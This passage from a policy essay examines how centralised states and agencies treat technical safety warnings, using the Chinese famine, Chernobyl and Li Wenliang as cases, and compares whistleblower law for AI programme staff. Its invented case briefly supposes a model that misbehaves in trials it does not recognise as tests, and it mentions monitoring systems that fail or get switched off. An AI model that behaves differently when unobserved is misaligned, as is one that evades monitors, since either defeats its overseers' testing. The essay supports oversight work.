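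In *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*, a working draft, He and Wu (2025) tested whether the purge had frightened the surviving officials into this behaviour. They took victim counts for 1,389 counties from local histories and compared how the counties fared before and during the campaign. They called grain collection excessive if it left less than 165 kilograms per person per year, roughly a subsistence ration. A county with 226 purge victims was 11 percentage points more likely to have excessive collection than a county with 55. Between the same two victim counts, the model's predicted death rate for a famine year rises from 26 to 28 per thousand. Officials in heavily purged counties were also more likely to exaggerate harvests.

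The party did not choose its victims at random, so something else about the heavily purged counties might explain their later suffering. He and Wu reply that the counties had followed similar paths until 1957. They also compare counties on either side of a break in the timing of the Communist takeover during the civil war, and find that those taken over later had more purge victims and more famine deaths. The local histories probably undercount victims, which could bias the estimates, most likely downwards.

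The officials who survived the purge kept quiet about problems and exaggerated good news to prove their loyalty. When superiors invite criticism and then punish the critics who come forward, the remaining staff learn how risky it is to speak, and very few of them will respond to a later invitation.

Ambition may have had the same effect as fear, but the best-known evidence for that is in doubt. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, attributed 16.83% of the excess death rate to differences in officials' political rank. The American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warned that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable, so the figure should not be used. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, made a narrower comparison between full members of the party's Central Committee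 and alternate members, who ranked below them and could still be promoted. The difference in grain procurement was three times as large near the dividing line as on average. That fits the idea that officials push hardest when promotion is within reach, but Kung was revisiting his own earlier subject and his result needs independent confirmation.

### Why a ruler may want some bad news

A government that silences everyone also deprives itself of information. Researchers call this the dictator's dilemma, and Matovski (2024), in *Martin K. Dimitrov. Dictatorship and Information*, notes that the idea is pervasive in work on dictatorships. Marquis (2023), in the interview *Martin Dimitrov on ‘Dictatorship and Information’*, explains that leaders who do not know how unhappy people are cannot judge how much to repress and how much to concede.

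Dimitrov's *Dictatorship and Information* (2023) studies the institutions that communist governments in Europe and China built to escape this problem. It distinguishes methods that assess discontent after people have shown it openly from more sophisticated ones that anticipate it. Strikes belong to the first group, because the trouble has already begun when leaders learn of them. Letters of complaint can give earlier notice. Dimitrov has argued from Bulgarian archives that a fall in the number of letters could be a bad sign, because people stop writing once they no longer expect an answer. If a safety office stopped receiving warnings, that could be a bad sign for the same reason.

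In a field experiment covering 2,103 Chinese counties, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016, *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*) found that about one-third of county governments responded to citizens' online demands. But answering a citizen poses little risk to a county compared with telling the province about its own corruption.

The political scientist Peter Lorentzen has modelled why the Chinese government sometimes lets journalists expose local officials. Exposure improves local government, which the centre wants, but it also shows discontented citizens how widespread the failings are, which may encourage them to rebel. Suppose a critical article is worth 3 to the ruler in better administration, and a revolt would mean a loss of 50. If the article has a 2% chance of setting off a revolt, the expected loss is 1, so he allows it. If rising tension increases the chance to 10%, the expected loss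 is 5, so he suppresses it.

On this reasoning, a state AI programme could be quite receptive to a report that one laboratory's managers had skipped a test, but hostile to a report that the whole programme depends on unreliable tests. It would also become less receptive in a crisis, when it would need the information most.

### Chernobyl and the shutdown button

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet design with a flaw in its emergency shutdown. Operators stop a reactor by lowering control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. In an RBMK, a length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of most rods. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there grew stronger for a few seconds before the absorber arrived. If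 nearly all the rods were fully raised, pressing the emergency shutdown button could increase the reactor's power.

Engineers measured the effect in 1983, during tests at the new Ignalina plant in Lithuania. INSAG-7, a reassessment of the accident published in 1992 by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, reports that the chief designer told the other RBMK plants about the effect and promised to change the design. He did not make the changes before the accident, and the plants did not add the precautions he had recommended to their operating instructions. According to INSAG-7, the belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise was apparently widespread.

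Specialists at the Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the science of the reactor, had also written to the designers about the effect. By later accounts, one of its physicists, V. P. Volkov, had pressed his superiors for years about the RBMK's weaknesses. The warnings had therefore reached people with the authority to act on them. But no regulator was independent enough to set them a deadline for fixing the fault, or to shut down the reactors until they fixed it.

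The operators at Chernobyl had much less information. They had a rule to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core, but their instructions described it mainly as a way to control how power was distributed. Nobody had told them that breaking it could make the shutdown system dangerous. During a test on the night of the accident, they let the number fall to about eight. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded. Steam forming in the cooling water raised the power further, which was another serious design flaw, and specialists have disagreed about how much each flaw contributed.

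Secrecy also made it harder to learn from earlier accidents. A 1975 accident at an RBMK reactor near Leningrad had revealed related weaknesses, but staff at other plants did not receive a full account of it. Even after the explosion, Soviet experts at an international meeting in Vienna in August 1986 put most of the blame on the operators. The advisory group largely accepted this in its first report and did not shift the emphasis to the reactor's design until 1992.

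Pan and Chen describe bad news that never reached the top. At Chernobyl the bad news did reach the top, but it did not lead to a repair or to clear instructions for the operators. An AI programme could fail in the same way even if nobody hid anything from the director. If testers know that a monitoring system fails under heavy load, but security rules keep this from the people who run the model, those operators may put the system under heavy load while believing that they are being careful.

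### Li Wenliang and the withdrawn reprimand

On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, told a private chat group of former medical classmates that seven people linked to a local seafood market had SARS. He attached part of a laboratory report and later added that the virus was a coronavirus whose exact type was still uncertain. He wanted his friends to protect themselves and their families and asked them not to spread the message, but screenshots soon circulated widely.

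The Wuhan police announced on 1 January 2020 that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours. Two days later, officers summoned Li Wenliang, a doctor, to a police station, where he signed a reprimand that accused him of making untrue statements and disturbing social order. He went back to work, caught the virus from a patient, and died on 7 February.

Li's death caused such public anger that the National Supervisory Commission, China's top anti-corruption body, sent investigators to Wuhan. On 19 March they reported that the police had issued the reprimand improperly and not followed correct procedures. The Wuhan police withdrew it the same day, apologised to Li's family and disciplined two officers. In April the provincial government named Li a martyr.

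Li's message was partly wrong because it called the disease SARS, when it was a new disease caused by a related virus. The police treated the error as grounds for punishment, although his practical advice was sound. Early technical warnings are often partly wrong but still useful, and a rule that protected only accurate ones would exclude most of them.

The case is an imperfect example of safety dissent, since Li wrote to friends and not to the people in charge. Zhang Jixian, a doctor at another Wuhan hospital, used official channels. She reported an unusual pneumonia to her hospital in the last week of December, the hospital told the local disease-control authorities, and the provincial government later commended her. The authorities therefore rewarded a warning made through official channels and punished one that spread outside them. The wider public learned how serious the outbreak was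 only in the second half of January.

The inquiry corrected the record almost six weeks after Li had died. It blamed the local police and did not address why higher authorities had told the public so little. That fits Lorentzen's model well, in which the central government accepts criticism of its subordinates. Such a review may deter police from acting against the next person who gives a warning, but staff deciding whether to speak will notice that it came only after a death and a national outcry.

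### Sakharov's objections

Andrei Sakharov was one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and the state made him a Hero of Socialist Labour, its highest civilian honour, three times. In 1958 he published a calculation that radiation from each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would kill about 10,000 people over thousands of years.

In July 1961 Sakharov passed a note to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, arguing against a return to nuclear testing. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the guests and told him to leave politics to the politicians. In September 1962 Sakharov tried to stop a large test that he thought merely duplicated another one. He appealed to the responsible minister and then to Khrushchev, but the test went ahead.

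For several years nothing worse happened to Sakharov, who kept his post and his access to secrets. He had some influence on policy in 1962, when he urged the minister to support a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones. The 1963 treaty took that form, though American and British leaders had suggested the idea earlier. In 1968, after his essay on peace and intellectual freedom appeared abroad, the authorities removed him from secret work. In January 1980, after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan, they banished him to the closed city of Gorky, where he remained until December 1986.

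Sakharov's reputation protected his job while he objected in private, but not after he went public. Even in private, it did not oblige anyone to answer his argument. His estimate of deaths from fallout was both a technical finding and an objection to policy. Khrushchev heard it as an objection to policy and dismissed the finding along with the objection.

### Whether centralisation is to blame

Researchers picked most of these cases because something had gone wrong, so they are weak evidence that centralised rule silences warnings. A fair test has to include centralised programmes that listened to experts and democratic ones that did not.

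The Soviet bomb programme gave physicists unusual protection. The party condemned modern genetics in 1948, and ideologists planned a similar conference against parts of modern physics for 1949, but it never took place. In a well-known account, Igor Kurchatov, the bomb project's scientific head, told the secret-police chief Lavrenti Beria that there could be no bomb without relativity and quantum mechanics. In China, after a mob beat the rocket scientist Yao Tongbin to death in 1968, during the Cultural Revolution, Premier Zhou Enlai ordered special protection for leading weapons scientists.

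A dictator who badly needs a technology can therefore protect the people who understand it and accept what they tell him about how it works. That protection covered knowledge that would help the weapon succeed, but Sakharov's experience suggests that it did not extend to advice that the state should use its weapons less.

Democracies have also ignored specialists, with fatal results. The United States lost the space shuttle Challenger three months before Chernobyl, after engineers at a contractor had advised against the launch. In both cases, managers had known of a flaw for years and had come to regard it as tolerable.

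The two governments differed more in what they did afterwards. An American presidential commission held public hearings and reported on Challenger within five months. Outsiders did not get a full account of the shutdown flaw until the Soviet Union was collapsing. Centralised rule seems to do more to delay the discovery and correction of a mistake than to cause it, though this conclusion is tentative because there are so few cases.

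These failures can also be traced to conditions more specific than centralisation. In the Chinese prefecture, the people who passed on complaints depended on those the complaints would embarrass, and the province had no other regular source. In 1957 the party punished critics of a policy and then asked the survivors to carry it out. At Chernobyl, the designers judged how serious their own mistake was. A centralised state makes all these conditions more likely, because one hierarchy controls careers, information and punishment. But a single agency or company in a democracy can reproduce them, and a central government can remove some of them, for example by giving the people who compile warnings a separate line of promotion. Someone assessing a national AI programme would learn more by checking for each condition than by asking how centralised the country is.

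### What Chinese AI scientists say in public

Some Chinese scientists have spoken publicly about extreme risks from AI. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI could pose a risk of human extinction. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, joined Western researchers in Beijing to sign a statement of "red lines" for AI. One red line was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models.

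The state tolerates and partly encourages these statements, since the party leadership called for a system of AI safety oversight in July 2024. They show that a scientist in China can discuss catastrophic risk without ending his career. But they concern AI in general and do not contradict a decision by those in charge, so they are not safety dissent. An engineer who told the head of a state-backed institute that its next model was too dangerous to train would take a different kind of risk, and public statements are a poor guide to how the institute would treat her.

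Arguments about safety are much harder to observe inside Chinese laboratories than inside American ones. An engineer who described one to a journalist might break both her contract and the law on state secrets, and Chinese media could publish her account only if officials tolerated it. A dispute that managers settled sensibly would leave no public trace. In the United States, much of what outsiders know about such arguments comes from people who resigned and wrote about them.

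An observer abroad can learn even less from silence than the director in the invented case did. Suppose ten serious safety disputes take place in Chinese laboratories in a year, and each has a 1% chance of becoming known abroad. The chance that foreigners hear of none is 90%. An observer who initially thought ten disputes and no disputes equally likely would still put the chance of ten at 47% after a year of silence. If each dispute had a 20% chance of becoming known, the same silence would lower the estimate to 10%.

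Other evidence would be more informative. A laboratory could publish its rules for handling objections, or announce that it had delayed a model after staff raised a concern. Former employees who have moved abroad could describe how their managers reacted to bad test results, though researchers would have to allow for the tendency of unhappy employees to leave. Pan and Chen could measure what one prefecture concealed only because somebody leaked its emails, and a comparable study of an AI laboratory would probably need a similar leak.

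## Establishing which staff the law protects

A law against reprisal makes speaking up seem less risky to an employee only if she can tell beforehand that it covers her. A warning is a *protected disclosure* if its content, its speaker and its recipient all meet the law's conditions. If any of the three does not, her employer may be free to dismiss her even if she was right about the danger.

The United States has no general law protecting whistleblowers, because Congress has protected one group of workers at a time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reports in *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) that most of the laws protect reports to government authorities but not to the press, and cover only certain industries or kinds of wrongdoing.

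### Protection by employer

Several of these laws rely on inspectors general, officials inside government agencies who investigate wrongdoing and report to the agency's head and Congress. Two other bodies enforce the civil servants' law: the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower complaints, and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. In the table, "U.S.C." stands for the United States Code, the collection of federal statutes.

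| Staff | Main law | Who may hear the warning | Remedy | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servants | Whistleblower Protection Act (1989, strengthened in 2012) | Anyone, if the information is not secret; otherwise mainly the Special Counsel or an inspector general | Special Counsel, then the Merit Systems Protection Board, then a federal appeals court | Intelligence agencies; policy-making posts; most policy disagreement |
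| Civilian contractors' staff | 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Congress, inspectors general, auditors, contract officials, law enforcement, the company's own investigators | Inspector general's investigation, agency order, then a federal trial | The press; work for intelligence agencies |
| Defence and NASA contractors' staff | 10 U.S.C. 4701 | Much the same | Much the same | Much the same |
| Intelligence staff and contractors | 50 U.S.C. 3234 | Supervisors, agency heads, inspectors general, the director of national intelligence, the intelligence committees | Review inside the executive branch | The press; most members of Congress; no lawsuit |
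| Military personnel | 10 U.S.C. 1034 | Any member of Congress, inspectors general, the chain of command | Inspector general's investigation, then a military records board | The press; no lawsuit for reprisal |
| Private AI company staff | California's SB 53; a patchwork elsewhere | In California, the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain managers | In California, a civil lawsuit | In California, contractors, most staff outside safety roles and lesser dangers |

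Civil servants are protected when they disclose concerns to the widest range of recipients, including the press. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to take marshals off overnight flights during a hijacking alert, and his agency fired him when it found out. The Supreme Court sided with him in 2015 because the disclosure broke an agency regulation but not a statute. An AI programme could remove this protection by classifying its test results, since the Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover anyone who gives classified information to the press.

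The Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other agencies, and it lets the president exclude any other unit whose main function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The exclusion applies to an employee only if the president makes it before the agency acts against them. If a national AI programme worked mainly for the intelligence services, the president could exclude its staff without asking Congress.

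The protection for contractors' staff began as a pilot scheme in the 2013 defence act, and Congress made it permanent in 2016 (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The statute covers reports of mismanagement and rule-breaking only if they relate to a federal contract, but it does not expressly set that condition for reports of dangers to public safety. Staff of an AI company that sells to the government might therefore already be protected when they report such dangers, although a court could require a connection to the contract.

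Military personnel have a right to contact Congress and inspectors general, but the Pentagon has tightened its complaint rules. According to *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks*, an analysis by the Project On Government Oversight, the new standards do not allow anonymous complaints and penalise "frivolous" ones. An officer on an AI project has more to fear from that penalty if she is unsure of her evidence.

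### When a danger is "substantial and specific"

All the federal laws in the table protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". This protection matters more for AI than the protection for reports of lawbreaking, because a company or agency can train a dangerous model without breaking any law.

The leading case concerns Teresa Chambers, who was chief of the US Park Police. In December 2003 she told the Washington Post that her force had too few officers to keep parks and parkways safe, and the Interior Department dismissed her in July 2004. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that whether a danger is substantial and specific depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. The Merit Systems Protection Board ordered her reinstatement in January 2011.

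An employee needs only a reasonable belief that the danger is real, not proof. Judges assess that belief by asking whether a disinterested observer who knew the same facts could reach the same conclusion. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that courts have not read this standard as requiring a catastrophe.

AI risks still fit the test badly. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that it is hard to predict what harm a powerful model will do or when, and that experts disagree widely about the risk. A judge who hears one expert call a danger serious and another call it negligible may decide that it is speculative.

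The twenty people in the invented case have good evidence on likelihood, because the model failed 5% of the 100 trials it did not recognise as tests. Their evidence on timing is weaker, because the training run starts in 14 days but the resulting model might not reach the public for months. Their evidence on seriousness is the weakest. If the harmful act was copying a password inside a simulated network, someone has to explain how the same behaviour would hurt people outside it.

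Their protection therefore depends partly on how they write the warning. "The model is unsafe" names no particular danger. A better warning would give the 5% figure and its uncertainty, describe what the model did, name the systems it will have access to after training, and explain why the fault will be harder to find later. If someone then discovers that the 100 trials simply contained harder tasks, they should still be protected, because their belief was reasonable when they wrote the warning.

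### Disagreement about policy

The Whistleblower Protection Act protects a civil servant who criticises a lawful policy decision only if she reasonably believes that her criticism reveals lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste, an abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger. This limit is sensible because policy decisions belong to elected leaders, and judges are poorly placed to second-guess them.

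*Stifling Dissent* (Van Schooten and Schwellenbach 2020), a POGO study of the procedures agencies provide for internal disagreement, found that this exclusion applies to many dissenters. To win protection for a complaint about a policy, an employee has had to show that the policy's faults are not "debatable among reasonable people", a phrase from a 2004 appeals court decision about gross mismanagement. This standard would exclude nearly every technical dispute about AI, since competent researchers disagree about how to interpret most safety tests.

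A member of the twenty should therefore base her report on the danger and avoid alleging mismanagement. If she writes that the director is reckless to start the run, she is criticising a discretionary decision that reasonable people could defend. She can claim protection if she writes that the tests probably understate the failure rate by a factor of ten and explains who might be hurt, even though this also undermines the decision. The act would still not protect a purely moral objection to training the model.

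An official dissent procedure does not necessarily protect the staff who use it. The act separately protects employees who exercise a right of appeal, complaint or grievance that a law, rule or regulation gives them. Agencies often create dissent procedures through internal policy instead, and the Office of Special Counsel told Van Schooten and Schwellenbach that it was "untested" whether the protection covered those procedures. The office did not say that staff who use them are unprotected, but employees cannot safely assume they are protected because no court has decided the question.

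Congress could settle the question by naming dissent procedures in the act. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that Congress would also have to amend the contractors' law, since many people working on a government AGI project would not be civil servants. Until then, a programme could give dissenters stronger legal protection by having an inspector general receive their reports, because the act protects civil servants who lawfully disclose information to one.

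The Constitution gives staff little protection for warnings they give at work. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not stop a public employer from disciplining staff for what they say as part of their official duties, which includes a tester's report of a failure rate. The tester can still use the Whistleblower Protection Act. The act places a heavier burden of proof on some employees whose regular duties include reporting wrongdoing, and POGO objects to this, but the burden is more likely to affect someone who investigates misconduct than an engineer who tests models.

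### The "reasonable belief" proposal

Hastings-Woodhouse describes a proposal to protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that speaking would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident. Current law requires a reasonable belief that a substantial and specific danger exists. Under the proposal, an employee who was quite unsure whether the danger existed would still be protected if she reasonably believed that a warning would make a catastrophe less likely.

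Suppose an engineer thinks a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that kills 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 100, the same as from a fault that is certain to kill 100 people. A court that gave a lot of weight to likelihood might protect a report of the certain fault and call the engineer's report speculative. The proposal would treat the two reports more equally.

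Critics can object that such a rule would also protect very weak claims. An employee who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion could say that his warning reduces it further. Another who expects to be dismissed for poor work could file a weak warning first to gain protection. Investigating weak claims also leaves less time for stronger ones.

The objection has some merit, but existing law limits the harm. Protection against reprisal doesn't require a director to accept a warning or delay anything. An agency may still dismiss a civil servant who has made a protected disclosure if it can show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. The word "reasonable" would also exclude claims with no evidence, though judges would have to decide what counts as reasonable in a field with few agreed standards.

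A low standard is more dangerous if the law also protects warnings to anyone. A mistaken warning to an inspector general wastes some time, but one to a newspaper could reveal how to defeat a model's safeguards. Congress could apply the "reasonable belief" standard to warnings inside the programme or to an official watchdog, and keep the stricter danger test for public disclosures. British law already requires more evidence for disclosures to wider audiences.

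### Private companies and the pending bills

Employees of private AI companies have no federal whistleblower law of their own. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes how these employees have tried to use laws written for other purposes. In July 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, about the company's restrictive staff agreements. They argued in part that OpenAI had misled investors by failing to meet its public safety commitments. On that theory, employees would have nothing to report if their company had made no safety commitments.

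State laws fill some of the gap. Wilson and colleagues count 44 states that forbid dismissals contrary to public policy, but courts usually expect the employee to identify a specific law that her employer broke. New York protects employees who report serious dangers to public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw the July attack on Hugging Face and told a government body about it.

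The White House accord has a similar weakness. GAO notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the agency most likely to enforce the companies' promises, has no statutory power to protect informants from retaliation. An engineer who told the commission that her employer had rigged the required audit would have to rely on some other law for protection.

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has protected some of these engineers since January 2026. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". Sayidali and colleagues explain that this term means a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Late amendments narrowed the group of eligible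 staff and weakened the safeguards, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

The limits on eligibility matter because the person who notices a fault may not work in safety. An engineer who repairs the training hardware might see that someone has switched off a monitoring system, but SB 53 would not protect her, because managing safety incidents is not her job. It also does not protect a contractor who sees the same evidence as a covered employee.

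A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would cover more people and more warnings. Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by the Republican Chuck Grassley, introduced it on 15 May 2025. The bill defines an "AI violation" as a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI, a legal think tank, considers the second part the most important in the bill, because it would protect a warning even if nobody had broken a law. The bill would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal a model.

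Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee who faced retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later go to federal court. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists reinstatement, double back pay and damages among the remedies, and notes that employers could not make staff sign these rights away. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the bill to pass but says it covers former employees and independent contractors and "stops there". Wilson and colleagues would add subcontractors, unpaid advisers and interns.

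The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. In June, he and the Democrat Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still debating at the start of December. If Congress does not pass the whistleblower bill by 3 January 2027, it lapses and its supporters have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers. The bill has sponsors in both parties, so a reintroduced version could still pass.

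Another proposal could weaken the protection that Californians already have. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would set federal safety duties for the most capable AI systems. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the wider package would, for three years, override state laws on how developers build models. Saxena also reports that one sponsor's office expects it to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress overrode all of SB 53 without passing a federal whistleblower law, safety staff in California would lose their main protection.

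### The bodies that enforce the law

Civil servants have the strongest formal legal protections, but since January 2025 President Trump has weakened the independence of the bodies that enforce them. He dismissed at least 17 inspectors general that month. A court later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reverse them.

In February 2025 President Trump dismissed Hampton Dellinger, the head of the Office of Special Counsel. Two cabinet members then ran the office, first Doug Collins and then Jamieson Greer, who was still its acting head when the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) wrote in 2026. Collins also ran the Department of Veterans Affairs, whose staff bring the office more complaints about personnel abuses than the staff of any other agency.

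Trump also dismissed Cathy Harris, the only Democrat on the Merit Systems Protection Board, and POGO reported that she was appealing to the Supreme Court. The board then had too few members to decide appeals for about six months of 2025. It had also lacked a quorum from January 2017 until March 2022, under presidents of both parties. An employee who won before one of the board's judges in those years could wait a very long time for the board to hear the agency's appeal.

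Supporters of these dismissals argue that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who should therefore control the officials who exercise it. Whether or not they are right in general, that control creates a conflict of interest in a national AI programme. The president would set the programme's goals and could also remove the official who investigates whether the programme punished an engineer for questioning them. A special counsel may still act fairly, but an engineer deciding whether to speak has less reason to count on it.

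A rule that the administration completed in February 2026 takes some civil servants out of this system by creating a category, Schedule Policy/Career, for posts that influence policy. POGO expects agencies to move tens or hundreds of thousands of employees into it. These employees will lose access to the Special Counsel and the appeals board, and will depend on their own agencies to enforce the ban on reprisal. The administration wants to make it easier to remove officials who obstruct an elected government's policies. Opponents are challenging the rule in court, but agencies have begun to reclassify staff.

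In an AI programme, the rule would probably affect senior safety staff first. A tester who calculates failure rates hardly makes policy, but the head of testing, who recommends how high a rate the programme should tolerate, clearly influences it. A tester promoted to that job could therefore lose her independent protection at the point when the director starts to listen to her.

### Britain, the European Union and China

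British law protects a wider range of safety warnings than American law does. Under the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, a worker can report that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger without showing that the danger is "substantial and specific", as American law requires. She needs only a reasonable belief to tell her employer. To tell an official regulator, she must also reasonably believe that her allegation is substantially true, and she must meet further conditions before going to the press.

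But the act excludes the armed forces and the staff of the three main intelligence agencies, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. It also does not protect anyone who commits a crime by making a disclosure. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, an intelligence officer commits a crime by disclosing any information about intelligence work without authority, even if the disclosure does no harm. Most other officials commit a crime only if the disclosure is damaging. In 2002 the House of Lords, then the highest court, confirmed in the case of the former MI5 officer David Shayler that defendants cannot argue that they acted in the public interest. The British government could therefore remove an AI tester's protection by moving her post from a civilian department to GCHQ.

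The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers a wider range of people, including contractors, trainees and volunteers in the public and private sectors. If an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it had another reason for treating her that way. She may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public faces an imminent danger. However, the directive protects only reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields, so a report of a danger that breaks no rule does not qualify.

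Since August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the act. The act requires companies that sell very capable models in Europe to evaluate them, so an employee could report that the safety evaluations were inadequate. The act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds them. The directive also leaves national rules on classified information in place. If a European government nationalised a laboratory for defence work, EU law would no longer cover most of what the laboratory's staff could report, and they would have to rely on national law.

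China's Work Safety Law allows employees to report hazards and forbids employers to cut their pay or dismiss them for it. Rules from 2018 offer informants rewards of up to 300,000 yuan. Officials who abuse their power to retaliate against someone who has complained also commit a crime. These laws are mainly about accidents at mines, factories and building sites. An engineer could use them to report a fire risk in a data centre, but they were not written to cover a model that deceives its testers.

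Her report about the model would also be subject to secrecy law. In 2024 China added controls to its state secrets law on "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do some harm if disclosed. A state-backed institute could treat almost any bad test result as a state secret or a work secret. Chinese law therefore encourages workers to report a hazard to the authorities but makes it dangerous to discuss one with outsiders, which fits how differently Zhang Jixian and Li Wenliang were treated.

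### The invented case under four employers

Suppose an engineer among the twenty writes the careful version of the warning, which gives the 5% figure, its uncertainty and who might be hurt, and a court would accept the danger as substantial and specific. Her legal protection in the United States still depends on who employs her and whom she warns.

| Her employer | She tells a manager | She tells an official watchdog | She tells a journalist |
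|---|---|---|---|
| AI company in California | Protected if she works on major safety risks, the danger is catastrophic and the manager has the right authority | Protected on the same conditions about her job and the danger | Not protected by SB 53 |
| Contractor to a civilian programme | Protected if the manager is responsible for dealing with misconduct | Protected | Not protected |
| Civilian agency | Protected | Protected | Protected only if the results are not secret |
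| Intelligence agency | Protected if the manager is in her chain of command or responsible for the subject | Protected, but cannot sue | Not protected |

If the government nationalised her company and made her a civil servant, she would no longer have to show that more than 50 people might be killed or injured, or that assessing major risks was part of her job. She could also take her complaint to the Special Counsel. The First Amendment, which does not protect a private company's staff against their employer, would give her some protection if she criticised the programme as a private citizen, outside her duties and without revealing secrets.

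But she would lose the protection of SB 53, because California's law applies to private developers. Staying with a contractor would not be enough to keep it, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably not help her as a civil servant either. Legal 500 describes it as a law for the staff of AI companies that would leave the Whistleblower Protection Act unchanged.

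An employee who warns about safety would have less protection if the government put the programme inside an intelligence agency. She could still warn her supervisor or an inspector general, and the law would still forbid reprisal. But the president decides how to enforce that ban, and she could not take her case to the Merit Systems Protection Board or sue. If she worked for a contractor, she would lose the protection of the contractors' law and depend on the same internal review as the agency's own staff.

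One of her colleagues knows that a manager signed off the tests despite knowing they were invalid. At a private company, the colleague could report this under SB 53 if the sign-off broke the safety framework that the law requires large developers to publish and follow. In a civilian agency, the Whistleblower Protection Act would protect the report if the manager had broken a formal rule, whether or not anyone was in danger. Another colleague objects to any government training such a model, but no whistleblower law in the table protects that opinion in itself.

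The government would therefore change its employees' rights by choosing the programme's legal form, perhaps without meaning to. Congress could prevent this if the law that set up the programme gave everyone who works on it the same protection and the same right to go to court, whoever pays them.

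## Choosing a procedure that decides technical disagreements

A law against reprisal may protect an engineer who warns her director, but it does not oblige the director to answer her. Several US agencies have separate procedures, usually called dissent channels, for answering such warnings. Some require the agency to decide the disagreement, while others require little more than a reply.

### Reporting a view and resolving a dispute

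A *reporting channel* delivers a dissenting view to leaders, who have to do little more than acknowledge it. A *resolution channel* requires an investigation of the view and a reasoned decision. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach compared the channels at six agencies in 2020 and found resolution channels mostly where staff disagree about technical questions.

The State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from 1971, is the best-known reporting channel. A diplomat who disagrees with a policy can send a message to the department's leaders through its policy planning staff. The department's rules have called for a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days, but nobody has to establish who is right. In July 2021, about a month before Kabul fell, some two dozen officials at the embassy there used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops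 left. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later said he had read the message and replied.

Diplomats who use the channel can also face hostility. When many of them objected to President Trump's travel ban in January 2017, his press secretary, Sean Spicer, said they should "either get with the program or they can go".

A reporting channel suits an objection to a programme's purpose but not a technical finding. If the director in the invented case reads that the failure rate may be 5% instead of 0.5%, she learns that her staff disagree but not which figure to believe.

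The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, has one of the most detailed procedures for resolving staff disagreements. Its staff can file a *differing professional opinion* (DPO) against a technical, legal or policy position that the agency has already adopted.

### The steps of a DPO

The NRC shortened the procedure in March 2026, but most of the evidence about DPOs comes from the longer version. Under the directive for that version, NRC (2023), staff first discuss the problem informally with their supervisor or the managers responsible for the disputed position. These talks have no time limit, and nobody has to keep a record.

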